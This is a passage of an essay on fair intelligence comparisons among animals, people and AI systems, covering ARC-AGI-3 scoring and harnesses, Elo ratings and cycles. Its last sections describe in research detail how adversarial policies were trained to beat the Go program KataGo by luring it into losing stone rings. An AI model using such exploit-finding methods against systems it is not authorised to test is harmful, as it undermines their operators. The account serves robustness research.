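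Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, accept that testers can't rule out every variable and suggest starting with a task that the animal ought to pass if the method suits it. New Caledonian crows did badly at a test in which an experimenter moved food by hand between hiding places. After training in following human hands, they did about as well as great apes. An easier task can also make failure on a harder one more informative. Several mammal species can find a reward after watching it move behind a screen, but lose track of it when it moves inside a container. Since they pass the first version, poor eyesight or lack of interest is unlikely to explain why they fail the second.

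Great apes, parrots and crows pass the container test, while some closer relatives of each fail it. Bastos and Taylor take this as evidence against Macphail, because if unsuitable methods caused the differences, they should be largest between distant relatives. This assumes that close relatives have similar bodies and senses, but they may not. Gibbons' hands, for example, are very different from chimpanzees'.

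A tester can also compare how each species does on different versions of the same task. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites experiments in which animals sorted images into categories. Monkeys learned faster when a single feature decided the category, but pigeons did not. Hunger or poor eyesight would tend to slow a pigeon on every version of the task, so neither easily explains why pigeons gained no advantage from the single-feature version.

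Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept half of Macphail's claim. They describe a task in which an animal sees a sample shape and must then choose the matching shape from two. Monkeys trained with two shapes learned the general rule and applied it to new shapes. Pigeons trained the same way memorised particular displays. But pigeons did as well as the monkeys when they had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and were trained with three shapes. Two shapes make only four displays, few enough for a pigeon to memorise, and a third shape raises the number to twelve.

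On this evidence, Colombo and Scarf argue that nonhuman species can do the same kinds of things, and that the main difference in their intelligence is how much a tester has to adjust the task. That adjustment can be measured, but the measure favours the species the task was first designed for. If psychologists had started with a task that suited pigeons, they might have spent decades adjusting it for monkeys.

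### Underrating and overrating machines

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what an agent is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A person who knows a language well still stumbles over words when tired. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, and should put the same restrictions on people and machines before deciding that one lacks an ability. For example, an image-recognition program that has to pick a label from a fixed list may label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which looks like a mistake no person would make. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people label such patterns from a list too, people tended to pick the program's label more often than chance would predict.

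*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways testers can underrate a machine by taking humans as the standard. They may overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, much as early testers of elephants overlooked the trunk's sense of smell. They may also accept that the machine succeeds but, because it works differently from a person, deny that it is competent.

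Some researchers made the same mistake with language models as was made with Ayumu. They found that models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

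Human tests can also overrate a machine, because they may not measure the same thing in it as in a person. Like skill at chess, a large vocabulary is a better sign of general ability in a person than in a machine, because a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. Its training data may also include the test questions and their answers. A human test given to a machine may therefore lack what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever group they belong to. A tester can look for this problem by checking whether the model gets the same questions wrong that people find hard.

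Reddy (2025) gives poor evidence for the claim, in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, that human–machine comparisons are meaningless. Reddy marked answers once by exact match with the expected wording and once by asking another model to judge them, and the two sets of marks differed greatly. On knowledge questions, every model got full marks by exact match and much lower marks from the judge. Exact matching should be the stricter method, since it rejects "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris". A fault in the marking would explain this result more simply than a large difference between kinds of mind.

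### Matching time, attempts and computing power

A tester who wants equal conditions has to decide what to make equal. If a person can test three ideas an hour and a program can test thirty, giving each eight hours lets the program test ten times as many.

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how much the choice of time limit can matter. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. The researchers gave them to AI agents and to 61 human experts. When each side had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Far stronger models have since replaced the 2024 models these agents used,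 so the point at which the experts took the lead is out of date. But the lesson about method still holds, because a tester who tried only one time limit could have declared either side the winner.

An agent's score can depend on how many tries it gets. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65 percent of the time. Counting the best try is reasonable when the agent can check its own work, for example by timing the code it has written. Otherwise somebody has to recognise the right answer, which may be most of the work of solving the problem.

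In November 2025 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate on the two-hour test it gave to engineering applicants. According to a footnote, the model made several tries and the score came from selecting among them. Without that method, and with no time limit, the model equalled the best candidate. Only this second result comes close to comparing one attempt with one attempt, and the candidates still had to finish within two hours.

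Testers can also match humans and AI models by cost. In *RE-Bench*, an eight-hour AI run cost about $120 in model fees, while METR paid its experts about $1,850 each on average, enough for 15 runs. Testers also need to match tools and the harness, which is the software that gives an AI model memory, tools and a format for acting. The harness can affect scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games.

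The right basis for comparing two minds depends on the purpose of the test. An employer choosing between a person and a program will want to compare them at equal cost. A bank testing whether an AI system could break into its computers should not limit the system to the hours or attempts a human would get, because a real attacker wouldn't.

### Agents in their contexts

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of matching can isolate an agent's own intelligence. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include other agents, language and technology. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when connected properly, so the ability to light it belongs to the whole circuit. Likewise, Kandula could reach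 the fruit only when he had something large enough to stand on. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is tied to particular tasks and contexts, and that the intelligence of different agents can't be measured on one scale.

The circuit analogy also suggests a reply. Someone can find out which of two batteries gives a brighter light by swapping them while keeping the same wire and socket. The result holds for that circuit, though the order might change in a different one. A tester can likewise compare gibbons and chimpanzees with raised strings, or two AI models in the same harness. The argument does count against calling one agent smarter without stating the conditions. But if the same agent stays ahead in many different contexts, including some chosen to suit the other agent, the best explanation is probably something about the agent that stays ahead.

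### Conditions to report

A reader can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the tester reports the conditions, including:

- how many agents took part on each side, how the tester chose them, and how many dropped out or never attempted the task
- what each side had to see, hold, read or write, and whether it passed an easier task that made the same demands
- how much practice, instruction and feedback each side had, and whether an AI model could have met the questions in training
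- what reward each side stood to gain, and any sign that it wasn't trying
- how much time, computing power and money each side used
- how many attempts each side made, and who or what picked the one that counted
- which tools each side had, and for an AI model, which harness
- how the tester marked the answers, and what happened to a correct answer in an unexpected form
- which of these conditions the tester varied, and whether the order of the agents ever changed as a result

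## Testing agents on games they have never seen

A tester can report how much practice each agent has had, but Chollet goes further by making practice part of the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposes measuring how efficiently an agent turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill, because a developer can raise an agent's skill by giving it more training data.

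### Chollet's formula

Without its many subscripts, his definition looks like this:

Intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the agent reaches on a task, multiplied by how much the tester values that task. P stands for priors, the part of the solution the agent had when it started. E stands for experience, the useful information it picked up while learning. G is the difficulty of generalising, which depends on how much the test differs from practice. If the simplest method that worked during practice also works in the test, G is zero.

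Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task where G is 0.5. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed 0.3 of experience, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second had priors of 0.6 and needed 1.0 of experience, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.25. They play equally well, but the first scores four times as high. Chollet's program that looks up moves in a huge table scores almost zero, because its experience is enormous and it hardly has to generalise.

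Chollet defines P, E and G in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly and a practical test has to approximate them. It can use tasks that are new to every agent, in the hope of keeping P small, and then count how much experience each agent needs.

Test designers also have to choose the range of tasks. Chollet limits it to tasks that people can learn, and he wants tests to assume only "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, space, number and other agents that psychologists find in young children. He argues that intelligence can be general only over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we know best. His reasoning resembles the no-free-lunch theorem.

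Chollet's measure gives a machine no credit for quickly learning things no person could grasp. His choice of which range of tasks to count is as open to dispute as the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, although he makes it openly. The objection is strong if the measure is meant to capture intelligence in general, but much weaker if it is only used to find out whether a machine can learn what people can learn.

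Priors are harder to deal with. An adult who grew up with video games brings far more than core knowledge to a new game, and a language model brings what it learned from much of the internet. A tester can't observe P for either of them.

### From picture puzzles to games

Chollet published the first version of his test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, recounts the test's history. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering.

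The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, and that the top score in that year's competition was 24 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second.

Some of this skill probably comes from training on ARC puzzles and others like them. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention the test or the colours, but the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its written reasoning. The foundation infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also suspects that developers have trained leading models on huge numbers of similar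 puzzles, which can be generated and checked automatically.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a purer example, a model that the company trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The model has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training it and producing its answers took about four hours in total on one graphics processor, and it solved roughly 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The same approach solved about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

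### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games, of which 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" and used for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the annual competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five action keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

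Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen, with one attempt at each and a limit of 30 minutes. Each game usually had about ten players, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation tested 414 candidate games this way.

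The claim that people can solve 100 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 games can be true even though most attempts fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, about 42 percent, reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these records.

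To score an AI on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. In an official test, that AI would score nothing, because the foundation stops a model after it has taken about five times as many actions as a person needs. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

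Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice the human number of actions on each, scores 25 percent on each. Those levels carry 6/15 of the weight, so it scores 10 percent for the game.

At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best player on each level, and no level could score more than 100 percent. In April the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level to 115 percent, so that high scores on other levels can help make up for one poor level. The score for a whole game is still capped at 100 percent.

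momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the human standard is noisy and that squaring punishes below-human play for no reason. The first complaint is justified. The median covers only people who completed the level, and on the last level of a game called bp35 there were two of them, out of 14 who tried. The foundation does have a reason for squaring, which is that an AI taking twice as many actions as a person would otherwise still earn half marks.

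Squaring makes the percentages easy to misread. Alberto took a score of 7.8 percent to mean that a model solved fewer than one game in ten, but an AI that finished every level of every game would get roughly the same score if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as humans.

### The scores in 2026

In March the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1 percent, and the foundation reviewed 160 of their games to find out why. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings. In a game called cd82, the player has to line up a bucket and dip it to reproduce a picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which one poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a way to reproduce the picture. The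 models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 identified one as possibly the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted moves as a result.

Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
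| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves.

The December figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's announcement. The foundation's own list of results confirms GPT-6.2's score of 100 percent in an entry under 17 November. It also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, without naming the harness. Faisal reports 81.2 percent for that model on the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from Anthropic's own settings.

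### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 percent on simple puzzle games. They found that the harness explained much of the low score. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning right after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

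OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One carries the model's private reasoning over from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games. The foundation's technical report calls the public games easier, while its later testing policy calls them harder. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so the comparison probably favors it.

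The foundation used a bare harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, without adding that of the engineers who build software around it. Anyone can write a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves, and the foundation released one to demonstrate this. A harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Because the harness helped in one case and not the other, it seems to have provided knowledge of particular games rather than a general ability to learn.

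That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but called general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now tests models with both a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own methods of managing memory.

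The choice of harness greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The outlet also admits that its own early coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

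But its headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory settings when it scored 38.3 percent on the public games, so most of the increase to 99.9 percent probably comes from a better model. The adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember their earlier thinking, and no tester would erase that memory after every move and leave them only their notes. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models through the same plain interface.

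### Whether the gains carry over

A private set of games protects against memorised answers, but it can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar games. In Chollet's terms, that training would add to the model's priors, and a score based on actions wouldn't show the difference.

Skill at the older puzzles didn't carry over well to the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 3.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

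The most direct evidence about unfamiliar games concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation attributed the model's record score on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning then tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5, although it led Anthropic's Fable-class models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

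On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Part of the July jump therefore looks like skill gained from training on similar games. The models that later came close to 100 percent need the same check, because their results can't be inferred from Opus 5's.

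OpenAI offers some contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent, also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel and explains its cards in words, so the model had much more information to work with.

### A hundred games from the app charts

The foundation's designers tried to make games unlike any that already existed. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead copied games that people already enjoy. They want to test machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for other people, with more weight on those that people are more likely to invent and pass on. They contrast this with weightings like Legg and Hutter's, which they say would mostly favour games nobody would build or want to play.

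The researchers began with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept popular and highly rated ones, and used a language model to pick out games that could be played within a few minutes and gave a clear score. That left 100 games. Another language model then wrote a simplified version of each from its description. Automatic tests caught bugs, and a human player suggested corrections until the game worked. The process took about half an hour per game. They published a tenth of the games and kept the rest private.

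In the human test, 106 people each played ten of the games, with two minutes per game. Seven AI models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model planned its next second of moves. With the pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people. The models also received a description of the game and could keep notes.

The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so very low scores reduce it sharply. The researchers set the median human score at 100 on each game and raised any score below 1 to 1. A model that equalled the median human on 60 games and failed completely on the other 40 would score about 16. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games. On most of the others, they reached 10 to 30 percent of the human level. They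 did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

These were models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The later Opus 4.6 scored only 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where the best models now score close to 100, so the 8.5 percent is weak evidence about current systems. The test also favours people, whichever models are tested, because its games come from the app charts and many players will have spent years on games like them.

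### Reading a low score and a high one

The foundation says that AI will have reached general intelligence when it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A low score on games that people can learn would be enough to show that a model falls short of this, unless the harness caused the low score. In July 2026, the harness partly caused GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent. With its memory restored, the model scored 38.3 percent, which was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

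A high score can't establish the same claim, because there are always other skills to test. GPT-6 Astra's result is still impressive. It shows that, given a memory, the model can work out the rules and aim of a small turn-based world, usually in fewer actions than the typical person who succeeds. These games don't test whether it can do so in real time, over months, or among other players who are trying to deceive it.

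How efficient the model looks also depends on what the tester counts. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players less than $20 a game, including the bonus for winning.

A system that does nothing but play these games can also get a high score. In a trial competition in 2025, a small image-recognition network won with 12.6 percent on three hidden games, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen. Faisal reports that a purpose-built system from the company Tufa Labs scored 72.6 percent in the 2026 competition. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less with the standard harness, though on a different set of games. A high score is better evidence of broad ability when it comes from a general-purpose model.

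The test can reveal something that people learn and machines don't, but not the reverse, because the foundation drops or revises any game that people can't solve. The total score is also capped at 100 percent, so it can't show how far the best models are ahead of people or of one another. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

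## Ranking agents by matches against each other

A match can often separate two agents that both reach a test's maximum score, because each makes the game as hard as it can for the other. Matches also need no marking scheme, since the winner is clear from the rules. The tester then has to rank the agents from their wins, draws and losses, often when not all of them have played each other. The usual method is the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players.

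### From odds to ratings

Elo ratings are based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive number for strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has 1, A wins three games in four. The odds multiply, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C, even if A and C have never met.

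Elo's scale replaces this multiplication with addition. A player's rating R is 400 times the logarithm (base 10) of the player's strength, so the strength is 10^(R/400). Putting that into the model gives A's chance of winning as

10^(Ra/400) / (10^(Ra/400) + 10^(Rb/400))

and dividing the top and bottom by 10^(Ra/400) gives the usual formula:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

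| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Large gaps are hard to measure because the estimates depend on rare upsets. To tell an 800-point lead from a 1,200-point lead, a tester has to distinguish one loss in about 100 games from one in about 1,000.

After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score), where K is usually 16 or 32. Suppose a player rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,800, and K is 32. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24. If the weaker player wins, their rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, to 1,624, and the opponent's falls to 1,776. If the favourite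 wins, they gain about 8 points and the weaker player loses the same number. When the weaker player scores 24 percent, their occasional large gains and frequent small losses cancel out, and both ratings stay roughly where they are.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a club would leave every prediction the same. This is why nobody can compare ratings from two groups that have never played each other. Kaggle Game Arena, a set of contests between language models, sets the weakest model on its chess list at zero, which puts the best at 1,648. That rating is no evidence that the model would be evenly matched with the many human club players rated near 1,648. Matches between the two groups would make their ratings comparable, though a dozen games would give only a rough comparison.

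### When no order fits the results

If one player always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating. The rating formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, although the winner is certain. More games won't correct this, because ratings settle once each player's total expected score matches its actual total. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this can happen while the prediction for every pairing is wrong. The same kind of cycle can arise when one agent counts as smarter than another if it does better on most tasks.

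Cycles also make the ranking depend on which players take part. If a second scissors player joins and everyone plays everyone, rock scores 2 points out of 3, each scissors player scores 1.5 and paper scores 1. Rock now leads, even though it hasn't improved. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which finds a mix of players that no other choice can beat on average, and rates everyone by their results against that mix. Adding another copy of scissors then doesn't change the ratings. But if one player beats all the others, the mix consists of that player alone, and results among the rest no longer count.

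A tester can also measure how much of a results table a ranking leaves out. Balduzzi and colleagues convert each winning percentage into log odds, which are equivalent to rating points. They then split the table into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can explain, and a cyclic part, which it can't. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that this split is unique.

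Suppose A scores 70 percent against B, B against C, and A against C. A score of 70 percent corresponds to a lead of about 150 points. Each player's rating in the transitive part is the sum of its leads divided by the number of players, which gives A (150 + 150)/3 = 100, B zero and C −100. These ratings put A 100 points ahead of B, B 100 ahead of C, and A 200 ahead of C, so Elo would predict scores of 64, 64 and 76 percent instead of the true 70 in each case. The leftover part is a cycle in which A has an extra 50-point edge over B, B over C, and C over A.

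The order of players in that example is consistent, since A is the better player in each of its pairings and C is the worse player in each of its own. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly like this, with a consistent order of players but gaps that are not additive. If so, a tester can trust Elo ratings more to show which player is better than to predict how often that player will win.

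However, full cycles do occur between serious players. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, and an older program called Zen. The first version won 70 percent of its games against the second, the second won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60 percent of its games against the first. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended system that describes each player's style with two more numbers predicted the right one in all three.

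Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked where such cycles are most common. They studied nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most games, they made about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varied how much each one searched, and added some designed to lose. Then they sorted the players into layers. The top layer was a group that formed an unbeatable mix. They removed that group and repeated the process with the remaining players to find the next layer. A large layer means many styles are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

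The layers were small at the top and bottom and widest in the middle, like the spinning top in the paper's title. Beginners who play terribly lose to everybody, and near-perfect players have few weaknesses for a particular style to attack, but players of intermediate skill have many. In Colonel Blotto, a game theory puzzle about dividing troops among battlefields, the layers instead kept growing as play improved.

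Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the players in it use their opening moves to signal an identity number and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The experiments are better evidence about players who are trying to win. But a sample of 1,000 search programs can only show that cycles near the top are uncommon in that sample, and a deliberate search may still find one.

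### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for ways to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and its users measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

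The researchers trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but not the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tempting it to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing in such positions, that adversary lost all 1,000 games.

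The second adversary won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by completely surrounding it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. This adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

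Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, one of the world's strongest players. Since KataGo beats the amateurs, the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to Czarnecki and colleagues, who expected cycles to fade as skill grows. Both findings can be right, because cycles may be rare among strong players chosen at random even if a deliberate search can still find a weak player that beats a strong one.

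A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

In response, KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training in December 2022. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two more ambitious repairs. For the first, the researchers alternately trained the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different design of neural network. KataGo's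 developer had suspected that the usual design evaluates groups of stones too locally. Each row of the table gives the result for an attacker trained or retrained against the defender named in that row.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
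| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Every defence coped well with the attacks it had trained on, but none could generalise to a slightly different ring, although people see little difference between the variants and find them equally easy to answer. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker that used it won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

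Since the vision transformer also failed, the researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spot. The latest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024. The release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list experimental support for training transformers, but no fix for the ring weakness.

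### Was the winner smarter?

If being smarter means winning head-to-head matches, the adversary was smarter than KataGo at Go. It won nearly every game without breaking any rules. Finding an opponent's weakness is a large part of what good competitors do, and a boxer who wins a title by exploiting an opponent's habit of dropping his left hand is still the champion. The adversary also outwitted KataGo in the ordinary sense, since KataGo didn't predict the capture until it was too late to prevent it.

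On the other readings, the answer is no. The adversary loses to people whom KataGo would easily beat, so it scores lower than KataGo on any average over a normal range of opponents. Its strategy works poorly even against similar programs. It won 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and under 4 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it hadn't trained against. And if noticing the weakness took intelligence, most of it belonged to the researchers and their training process. In Chollet's distinction between a process and its product, the adversary is the product.

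The match was also lopsided because the adversary had practiced for millions of moves against a KataGo that couldn't learn in return, an advantage the score doesn't reflect. A human champion who lost a ring of stones like that would study what had happened. Allowing both sides to learn would be fairer, and the nine-round experiment came close to that. Finding new attacks in that experiment took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, yet the final attacker still won 42 percent of its games.

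The second answer seems better for the adversary, which is a poor Go player by any normal standard. But its wins still reveal a weakness in KataGo, which didn't learn to defend against the ring attack from a great many examples, though a novice can learn to do so from a short explanation. "Superhuman at Go" fairly described KataGo's results against everyone who had played it in the normal way, but people had read it as a description of how well KataGo understood the game.

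### Language models at the board and the card table

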